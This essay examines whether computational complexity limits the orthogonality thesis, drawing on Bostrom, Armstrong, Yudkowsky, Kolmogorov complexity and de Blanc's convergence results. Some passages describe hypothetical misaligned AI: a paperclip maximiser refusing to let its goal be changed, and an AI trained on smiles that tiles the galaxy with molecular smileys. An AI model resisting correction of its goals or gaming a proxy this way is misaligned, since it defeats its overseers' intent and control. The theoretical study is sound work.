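# Whether computational complexity makes some terminal goals harder for agents to pursue

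## The orthogonality thesis and its exception for intractable goals

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a machine far more capable than any person could devote itself to curing diseases, counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. Writers on AI risk mostly use it to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right values and adopt them without anyone's help.

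Careful statements of the thesis apply it to "almost" any goal because they exempt some, chiefly goals that are too complex for an agent to store or too hard for it to work out how to achieve. If the exemption covers only a few unusual goals, the thesis is largely unaffected. If it also covers goals that people care about, or if some goals take much more computation to pursue than others, the thesis could be true and still be a poor guide to what real agents will want. Computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that measures how much time and memory problems require, offers one way to find out.

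An agent is anything that picks its actions for the results it expects from them, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Its terminal goal (or final goal) is what it values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means, as most people pursue money. Theorists usually represent a terminal goal with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. For a paperclip maximiser, the standard example, the score is the number of paperclips that ever exist. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it might meet. Pursuing a goal is then a search problem, where the task is to find a policy that leads to high scores among all those open to the agent.

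### From Bostrom's thesis to Yudkowsky's

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He deliberately uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he can still plan flawlessly, which makes him intelligent for Bostrom's purposes. The thesis therefore doesn't depend on whether there are moral facts that a fully rational being would obey.

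The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possible agents, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal might not be easy in practice, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. He also thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts the sand grains on Boracay than one with human-like values. So the founding paper already treats some goals as harder than others, though the difficulty is for the builder rather than the agent.

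Bostrom also attaches what he calls "weak constraints" to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations. An agent may only count as having a motivation if that motivation is connected to its decision-making, which takes processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing matter most for the least intelligent systems, which is perhaps why Bostrom treats them as secondary to the main idea.

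Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, is stricter. He concedes at the outset that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and limits it to goals that have "feasible complexity" and make no intrinsic reference to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes goals so long to describe or so slow to consult that they would cripple the agent. He claims that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal that meets both conditions, but leaves open whether an existing agent could move freely from one goal to another. For agents that people could actually build, he defends the even weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals.

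Self-referring goals are a separate exception. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will make itself less efficient, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. The same can happen to an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong also mentions an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a given consistent reasoning system cannot prove.) The statement changes as the agent improves, so it stays out of reach. Goals like these conflict with intelligence because of their content, and more computing power would not help, so they can be set aside in a study of computational complexity.

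Armstrong explains "feasible complexity" with extreme examples and gives no measure of it. The most explicit attempt to define the exception is in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital that presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument. He separates two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself: "the agent is as tractable as the goal."

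Let $C(U)$ be the computation needed to find a policy that scores well on the utility function $U$ in a given world, and let $A(U)$ be the least computation needed to run an agent that values $U$ terminally and scores equally well. Weak orthogonality is the claim that such an agent exists whenever $C(U)$ is feasible. Strong orthogonality is the claim that $A(U)$ is at most negligibly greater than $C(U)$.

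Neither claim implies that $C(U)$ is the same for two different goals. If one goal were a million times harder to plan for than another, strong orthogonality could still hold. The agent with the harder goal would just get less of what it wants. Complexity could still weaken the thesis in two ways. $C(U)$ may be out of reach for a great many goals, in which case the thesis is true but covers little. Or $A(U)$ may be well above $C(U)$ for some tractable goals, in which case the strong form is false.

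### A goal that nobody could pursue for any money

Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal, given on Arbital, is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a widely used hash function, a procedure that turns any digital file into a short string of fixed length, in this case 512 bits, so that even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated result. An agent relying on chance would get zero about once in $2^{512}$ tries, or about once in $10^{154}$. To do better, it would have to know the state of everything, including itself, control that state exactly, and work back from a hash of zero to an input that produces it, which hash functions are designed to prevent.

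That example mixes a physics problem with a computing problem. A simpler goal, producing any file whose SHA-512 hash is zero, involves only the computing problem. The goal can be stated in one line, and a laptop can check a candidate file in a moment. But SHA-512's designers intended there to be no way of finding such a file that is much better than trial and error.

Armstrong's exception is about whether an agent can have a goal, and Yudkowsky's is about whether anyone could achieve it. The humble version shows the difference. The goal is short and quick to check, so it is of feasible complexity and Armstrong's restricted thesis covers it. A brilliant agent could have this goal and fail at it. Under Yudkowsky's version the goal is exempt, because the search is hopeless. The two also disagree about contradictory goals. Yudkowsky includes "make the number of apples on this table both even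 and odd" among the things nobody could optimise. Armstrong allows an intelligence to aim at a disproof of modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The intelligence would quickly see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which, he notes, mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky argues that building an agent to pursue a tractable goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose powerful aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth, or even a galaxy's worth of resources, for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty making a great many paperclips. They would also remember to harvest food, because they would need it to keep working. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do whatever the paid humans do.

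Complexity theorists would recognise this as a reduction. A problem A reduces to a problem B if anyone who has a method for solving B can cheaply turn it into a method for solving A; B is then at least as hard as A. Here A is the search that faces an agent valuing some outcome X, and B is the search that faces someone who gets paid for X. Step by step, with X for paperclips or anything else:

1. The aliens offer someone a payment for each unit of X, so large that it outweighs everything else this person wants.
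2. To earn it, the person must answer two questions. How much X would result from a given policy? And how can one find a policy for which the answer is high?
3. Both questions are about the world. The correct answers do not depend on why anyone is asking.
4. An agent that values X for its own sake has to answer the same two questions, and no further ones.
5. So whatever method the paid person could use, the agent could use too, and it can do at least as well.

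In the third step, a person paid $m$ per unit of $X$ looks for a policy with high expected $m \times X$, while the agent looks for one with high expected $X$. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the same policy is best for both, and translating one problem into the other takes no extra computation.

Armstrong had made a closely related argument. He wrote that denying the thesis for a goal G means claiming that no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal. The denier must then accept that a designer with unlimited resources would fail to make one, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to try, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong also counts the society as an algorithm, so the denier must hold that motivated people could not achieve G either. He finds these claims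 extraordinarily strong. They are for paperclips, but it is quite believable that a motivated society would make no progress on the zero hash in a million years. These implications therefore count against the denier only if we already know that G is feasible.

Yudkowsky's version has the advantage of providing a test for any goal X: could you, or a superintelligent version of you, get a lot of X if you were paid enough? Arbital also applies this test to kindness. On its account, a nice AI is possible to the extent that a person paid a billion dollars to be nice to someone could say how to do it. The thesis does not guarantee that an agent could pursue a goal too vague to guide a well-paid human.

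The third step fails for some goals, and Yudkowsky excludes them from the thesis. His example is "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". This goal specifies the thinking that has to lead to the result, so the reason for asking is part of the task. He also does not claim that every agent design can take every goal. The thesis requires only that each goal it covers has at least one suitable design. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, and it would not be easy to make it value diamonds in the outside world.

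The fourth step is the most worrying because the payment example doesn't show that an agent can easily keep valuing X while it learns, rewrites parts of itself and builds successors. A person working for alien money only has to keep wanting money. Yudkowsky addressed this gap by stipulating that the tractability of a goal covers only the search for actions in the outside world that would achieve it. If it were especially difficult to work out how to keep pursuing X, or what kind of successor would want X, for every X except kindness to all sapient life, that would count against the thesis. A defender could not reply that X was an intractable goal all along. Arbital explicitly states that orthogonality should be true in practice, not because the problem has been conveniently defined.

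This rule is fair, and it leaves the strong form open to challenge. To support the strong form, Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders, and that a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become anything else. This gives the agent a motive to keep its goal but doesn't show how much computation keeping it would take. The article also cites mathematical models of agents that modify themselves while keeping their original preferences. As of early 2017, the most advanced of these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it considered, far more than any real machine could provide. In the discussion below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that every goal could be pursued with equal efficiency.

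Another commenter there complained that the argument from search seems to be about how hard various goals are to accomplish, when the question was how hard they are to hold. That is true of the alien story. The same commenter suspected that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis and then rely on a useful but implausible one. If the permitted goals are "whatever goals powerful cognitive agents can have", the thesis is a tautology. The exception for intractable goals risks making it a tautology in the same way, unless intractable goals can be identified without first asking which agents exist.

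### How complexity theory measures difficulty

To apply complexity theory to goals one needs a mathematical model of a world to pursue them in. The usual choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the states that may come next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no difference. A reward function $R$ scores single steps. Starting from a state $s_0$, a policy $\pi$ has the value

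$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Picture a small robot workshop. The state records how much wire is left, how full the battery is and whether the bending machine has jammed; the actions are to fetch wire, recharge, clear the jam or bend; each finished paperclip earns a reward of 1. To give the robot a different goal, one changes $R$ and leaves the workshop alone.

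Some goals don't fit a function that scores one step at a time. For example, "visit each room exactly once" can be scored this way only if the state records which rooms have been visited. Some theorists therefore work with objectives, which score an entire infinite sequence of events at once.

The complexity of a problem is how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size $n$ of the input. Theorists usually quote the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. They call a problem tractable if the growth is at most polynomial, like $n^2$ or $n^3$. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

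Applying this to goals requires care about what "size" means. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has $2^{300}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless to someone who starts from the 300 facts. Worst-case complexity is also defined for families of inputs of growing size, whereas one particular goal in one particular world is a single input. For any single input, some trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. The statement "this goal is intractable" therefore has a precise meaning only when it refers to a family of goals or worlds.

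Theorists sort problems into classes, mostly using yes-or-no questions such as "is there a policy worth at least 50?" The class P contains the problems a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The employee can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but finding such a list by trying every group of 300 would take far too long.

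PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length, where a strategy must have an answer to every reply. Planning in an uncertain world is similar, because a policy has to cover whatever may happen. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a computer can check the candidate solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory.

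A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way. Tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are known, including map colouring and tour scheduling, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. To show that a kind of goal is hard to plan for, a theorist reduces one of these problems to it.

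All of this rests on the conjecture that P differs from NP. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would be tractable. Mathematicians settled many famous questions in 2026, but on 3 December 2026 Computational Complexity described this one as still open, and as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. They also quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who feels "in my bones" that a proof of this is not far off. Fortnow also expects P and NP to differ, but he doesn't expect people or machines to prove it in his lifetime. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP.

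Two related questions were settled that autumn. In November, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for polynomials computed using only additions and multiplications, are different. This agrees with what most people expect of P and NP but doesn't settle that question.

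The other result refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP that many researchers had relied on. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, and then Anthropic, proved it false in October. The new algorithms' running times grow more slowly than any such exponential, though still much faster than any polynomial. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but those that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

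The refutation has changed nothing in practice so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm remains a plain exhaustive search until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it still tries everything on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or might differ from NP while existing software still solves the cases people care about well enough. A proof that a family of goals is NP-hard is therefore good evidence that no single method handles every member of the family efficiently, but much weaker evidence about the difficulty of any goal that a real agent is likely to have.

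The zero-hash goal is a less secure example of an intractable goal than its fame suggests, because nobody has proved that SHA-512 resists inversion. Checking a candidate file is fast, so inverting such functions is an NP-type search, and a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would make it feasible. Basu and Sabin note that AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in late November that a major theoretical advance in code-breaking was about to appear, that it would not endanger systems now in use, and that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed. If SHA-512 could be inverted in practice, Yudkowsky's exception would no longer apply to the single-file version of the goal, even though what the agent wants would be the same. The exception would still apply to the version about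 the universe, since nobody can read or steer the state of everything.

### Five costs of a goal

A goal can be hard to pursue for several reasons, and the orthogonality thesis treats them differently. The goal may take an enormous amount of information to write down, or a long time to evaluate for a given outcome. Armstrong's "feasible complexity" requirement excludes such goals. Planning may also be hard, because even an agent that already knows how its world works has to search for a good policy. Yudkowsky's exemption applies to this difficulty, as do the complexity classes. Most agents don't know how their world works and have to learn by acting in it, and for some goals no finite amount of experience may be enough.

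Conveying a goal means getting it into another agent, by writing it down, by training or by example. Bostrom's footnote is compatible with this being very hard, since the thesis is only about which agents are possible. But the difficulty matters a great deal for predicting which agents will come to exist. The last difficulty is keeping the goal while the agent changes and while rivals with other goals compete with it for resources. The strong form of the thesis rules out extra difficulty of this kind for a goal that is otherwise tractable.

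## Goals that are long to state or slow to evaluate

Armstrong gave two examples of the goals he exempted, one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and another that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. He thought neither agent could function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. The obstacle is space in the first case and time in the second, and a goal can require little of one but far too much of the other. Whether anyone could achieve the goal is a separate question.

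### Measuring the length of a goal

Space has the better-developed theory. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer, which can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string that alternates 0 and 1, which can be described briefly as "32 repetitions of '01'". A random-looking string of the same length presumably has no description shorter than itself. For a goal, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its utility function.

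A goal's description length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. To use a program in a different language, one can put an interpreter for the old language in front of it. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, no description grows by more than 20,000 bits. This is why Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, can call the measure universal. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can change which of two short ones is shorter. For example, in a language that has "make paperclips" as a built-in instruction, no goal is simpler than making paperclips. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) raises a similar worry about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI ranks as the most intelligent agent only if the measure of intelligence uses exactly the same universal machine as AIXI does.

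Conditional complexity is often the useful measure of a goal's length. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as input, so $K(\text{goal} \mid \text{world-model})$ is the number of bits needed to specify the goal to an agent that already has a model of its world. Written from scratch, the paperclip goal needs definitions of wire, shape and perhaps matter. But an agent that already has a million concepts, including paperclips, needs only an index to specify which one it wants, and that takes twenty bits.

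Description length can also be used to assign prior probabilities to goals. The simplicity prior gives each object $x$ a weight of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is its description length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The idea comes from feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program. A given program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs are more likely. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses these weights to define intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable environments, each with a built-in goal, with simpler environments counting for more. The training of real systems may not follow anything like this prior.

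Armstrong's limit on length excludes nearly all goals, as a simple count shows. The world of 300 yes-or-no facts has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states. A goal that only sorts these states into good and bad can always be stated by giving one bit per state. For most such goals no program is much shorter than that list, because there are far fewer short programs than goals. A list that long would not fit on five planets the size of the Earth, which would store less than $10^{51}$ bits at one bit per atom. So "almost any goal" is false if it means a proportion of all utility functions. But the excluded goals are enormous tables with no pattern, which nobody could name or want, and any goal that fits in a human brain is very short by comparison.

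### Length, checking time and difficulty

The zero-hash goal takes one line to state, but as far as anyone knows it is hopeless. Other goals are long to state but easy to achieve. Suppose an agent wants to print a particular random string of a billion bits, which it has in storage. A typical random string has no description shorter than itself, so the shortest description of this goal is about a billion bits long. That is only 125 megabytes, and a laptop could print the string in seconds.

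People easily confuse how long a goal takes to state with how hard it is to achieve. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes to measure a goal's complexity by the shortest description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. But the paper's scale, which runs from no goal to "unbounded" complexity, mostly ranks goals by what the agent has to do, such as carrying out a complicated sequence of actions or balancing many subgoals. The random string would rank near the bottom of that scale, even though its description length would put it near the top.

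One could object that printing a stored string is hardly a goal, since the description already contains the whole plan. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure, due to the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, that makes this objection precise. To score a policy, one looks for a utility function that the policy serves well, then subtracts the length of that function from the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well. The larger the difference one can find, the more goal-directed the policy. AIXI scores infinitely high, while a policy with no pattern scores close to zero. The string printer also scores close to zero, because the shortest policy that prints the string and the utility function that rewards printing it both have a length of about a billion.

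The example still works if we change it slightly, so that a robot must lay a billion black and white tiles in a given random order in a city where deliveries fail and the weather interferes. The goal is as long to state as before, and the robot now has real planning to do, but none of it is especially hard.

Evaluation time, or how long it takes to score a given outcome, is a third quantity. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, imagines a machine with perhaps 100 internal states that picks out what humans value by re-running whole evolutionary histories. It creates and discards a hundred billion sapient races until one of them turns out relatively similar to humanity. A few hundred bytes would be enough to write the machine down, but the computing power it needs is wildly unrealistic. (Yudkowsky also objects to what the machine would do to the hundred billion races.)

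Slow evaluation does not imply that a goal is hard to achieve, either. Suppose an agent wants to set up a chess position from which White, moving first, can force a win. Deciding whether an arbitrary position meets this goal can take a very long search. But the agent chooses the position, so it can give White a king and a safe queen and leave Black with only a king.

| Goal | Length of description | Time to check an outcome | Difficulty of achieving it |
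|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a file whose SHA-512 hash is zero | Short | A moment | Hopeless, as far as anyone knows |
| Print a given random string of a billion bits | About a billion bits | Seconds | Easy |
| Set up a chess position that White can force to a win | Short | Very long for some positions | Easy |
| Satisfy the values that the 100-state machine would pick out | Short | Beyond any real computer | Unknown, because nobody can run the check |

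Complexity theorists do have a measure that combines length and time. Levin's version of description length, as Hutter explains it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) + \log \text{time}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

On this measure, a program of 1,000 bits that runs for $2^{200}$ steps scores 1,200, the same as a program of 1,200 bits that finishes in a single step. The logarithm suits Levin's purpose of finding an unknown program by trying all of them, because each extra bit of length doubles the work of that search. But it is a poor guide to how much computation a goal requires of an agent, because an agent that consults its goal has to run every step, and it will never get through $2^{200}$ of them.

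Armstrong's twenty-year goal looks less clearly crippling than his five-planet one. An agent need not consult the exact definition of its goal before each action. It can work from a rough estimate and check rarely, much as people raise children for decades before they can tell how it went. How well this works depends on the estimate, and an agent with no information except the slow check would have nothing to guide it between checks. Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent only has to maximise its reward, but then whoever sends the signal has to spend the twenty years on the check.

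### What a goal adds to the size of an agent

Description length also offers a way to make strong orthogonality exact. According to Arbital, the agent that pursues a tractable goal need not be especially complicated. Some critics take this as a claim about the length of the agent's code:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. This reading counts bits, whereas $A(U)$ and $C(U)$ count computation, so a result about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

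Half of the equation is easy to prove, at least for a modular agent, one in which the goal is a separate component. Suppose that some planning program $P$ takes any utility function as input and searches for policies that score well on it. Write down the shortest version of $P$, which takes $K(P)$ bits. After it, write the shortest program for the utility function $U$, which takes $K(U)$ bits. Then add $c$ bits of connecting code that runs $P$ with $U$ as its input. The result is an agent that pursues $U$, and its length is $K(P) + K(U) + c$. The shortest such agent may be shorter than this but cannot be longer, so

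$$K(\text{agent}) \le K(P) + K(U) + c.$$

The only technical requirement is that the computer can tell where one program stops and the next begins. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the same inequality for any two objects and comments that coding them separately never helps. The substantial assumption is that $P$ exists and works about equally well for every $U$. If a planner needs different shortcuts for different goals, those shortcuts take up bits too.

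The other half of the equation is false in general, and this is the critics' main objection. A goal can reuse parts of the mind that pursues it. If a mind works by building algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and the world, then a goal stated in terms of those structures needs fewer additional bits than one that brings its own vocabulary. The saving has an exact size,

$$I(P;U) = K(P) + K(U) - K(P,U),$$

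where $K(P,U)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the algorithmic mutual information between two objects, and it is close to zero when they have nothing in common.

Reuse refutes the equation but not the strong thesis as Arbital states it, which denies that an agent with a tractable goal needs anything extra. Reuse makes some agents shorter than the sum of their parts and makes none longer, even those with alien goals. The critics can fairly reply that this makes some combinations of mind and goal more natural than others. How much that matters depends on how much shorter those agents are.

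The discount cannot exceed the length of the goal, because one cannot save more bits than the goal takes to state. A capable mind, however, needs a long description. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to $n$ bits must have a description of at least about $n$ bits. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step, yet the program is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. So every short predictor fails on some short sequence, even with unlimited computing time and data.

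The theorem sets a minimum only for minds that are general in this demanding sense. It does not give the size of a mind with human abilities, since people cannot learn every pattern up to some length either. For a rough comparison, suppose a mind takes up 100 gigabytes and its goal takes 1,000 bytes, Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for an exact specification of worthwhile happiness. Even if the mind already contained the entire goal, that would save at most 8,000 bits, a hundred-millionth of the total.

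Saving 8,000 bits makes almost no difference to an agent that has to store and run its own code. But the simplicity prior depends on the absolute difference in bits, so the same saving multiplies the agent's weight by $2^{8000}$, however large the rest of its mind is. The reuse objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that an agent with an odd goal can exist and work efficiently. It could matter a great deal, though, for predicting which agents a process that favours short programs would produce.

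Learning may also change what a goal costs. A more intelligent agent might come to describe the world in terms that its old goal never mentions, as physics never mentions paperclips. Let $W_1$ be the old world-model and $W_2$ the new one. Then

$$K(U \mid W_2) \le K(W_1 \mid W_2) + K(U \mid W_1) + c,$$

because the agent can rebuild the old model from the new one and then apply the old description of its goal. The extra length is at most the cost of recovering the old vocabulary, and it is close to zero if the agent simply keeps a copy. But if the old vocabulary was vague, keeping it will not help. Someone who has only ever thought about steel paperclips may have no view on whether a simulated one counts. The agent then has to decide something that its goal had left open, and no amount of storage will do that for it.

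### Whether human values are long

The best-known claim about the length of a goal concerns human values. Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that a superintelligent system can be made to turn out well, but not with a simple design. It recommends that such a system learn human values in detail and inherit them. In his later article, Yudkowsky states the underlying claim in terms of description length. An AI that did the right things "without further looking at humans" would need a large amount of data in its utility function.

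The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These do not seem to reduce to one another. A happiness maximiser with little power might promote freedom because freedom tends to make people happier, but a very powerful one would not need freedom and would fill the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness.

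Yudkowsky also imagines someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. When corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each correction supplies a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones.

He splits the claim into three parts: human value consists of many independent facts, no short principle generates them, and small errors are disastrous. He calls the third part fragility. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, because the missing bytes could be the ones that require somebody to be conscious. Fragility does not follow from length, since a long goal could be robust and a short one could go badly wrong after a single change. A long goal can also lead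 to a simple future, as *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues.

Yudkowsky supports the second part, that no short principle exists, by noting that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true proportion is far smaller, below 1 in $2^{79}$. But the argument applies to strings chosen at random, and nobody chose human values that way. A table of planetary positions also looks like a list of unrelated facts to anyone who does not know the law of gravity. Failed attempts to find a short principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, are better evidence, though only about the attempts people have made.

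It is probably not possible to prove that a particular goal has no short description. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal theory cannot prove that any particular object's description length exceeds a certain bound, which depends on the theory. Bédard traces the result to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase itself describes the number in nineteen syllables.

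Suppose all the same that human values $V$ have a very long description. An agent with a good model $W$ of the world, including the people in it, already has most of the information. The inequality

$$K(V) \le K(W) + K(V \mid W) + c$$

allows $K(V)$ to be large while $K(V \mid W)$ is small, as long as $K(W)$ is large. "Whatever these people would want if they knew more and had longer to think" is a single sentence. Yudkowsky's claim leaves room for this. It applies only to AIs that do not look further at humans, and what it rules out is a simple solution that is also "non-meta", meaning one that states the values directly and not by way of the people who hold them. His 100-state machine implies that $K(V)$ itself might be small, even without a model of people, if running time were no object. The defensible version of the claim is therefore that no description of human values is at once short,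 affordable to run and independent of any data about humans.

The pointer makes the goal slower to evaluate, because working out what people would want after long reflection could take an agent far longer than looking up an answer in a list. A short pointer can also specify the wrong goal. *Magical Categories*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, quotes a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build in the recognition of human signals.

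Hibbard may well have been right about recognition, but that doesn't settle the disagreement. A machine could have excellent concepts of both happiness and a smile, with equally short pointers to each. In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky describes training an AI on examples of smiling people labelled as valuable. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once the AI is clever enough to have better options, it makes the molecular smileys. If twenty bits are enough to pick out any of a million concepts, a builder can specify the right one very briefly, but about a million wrong ones are just as short to specify.

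The length of human values is a problem for the person who has to convey them to an agent. An agent that already had the right pointer to those values would have a description hardly any longer than that of an agent that wanted paperclips, so the length of human values is no reason to exempt them from the orthogonality thesis.

### Goals with no expected score

Some goals are short, and quick to evaluate as events unfold, yet a certain kind of ideal agent still cannot use them to choose between policies. The agent is uncertain which environment it is in, so it rates a policy $\pi$ by its expected utility, a sum over all the environments $q$ that it considers possible:

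$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{q} P(q)\, U(\text{what happens if the agent follows } \pi \text{ in } q).$$

If there are infinitely many environments, the sum may not converge. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, examined a simple case in which the environment takes one number and returns another, and the agent's utility depends on the number it gets back. He found that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that its scores never go beyond some fixed limits. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, under four assumptions:

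- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
- These probabilities have a computable lower limit: given any program for an environment, one can compute a positive number that its probability is sure to reach. The simplicity prior meets this condition.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
- Utility has no upper bound, and a program can find finite stretches of perception that guarantee a score above any number one names.

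Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower bound, in the same computable sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because a short program can output a very large number. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least as much as the program's output. The utilities of these environments grow as fast as $B$, but their probabilities cannot shrink that fast because they have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore at least 1, so the sum cannot converge. More experience does not help, because the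 same argument applies whatever the agent has seen.

A paperclip maximiser meets these conditions if it counts the paperclips it will ever see, but not if it cares about paperclips it never sees, because its utility then depends on more than its perceptions. De Blanc thinks the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions may be the paper's most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. He suggests that the argument might extend to some other utility functions.

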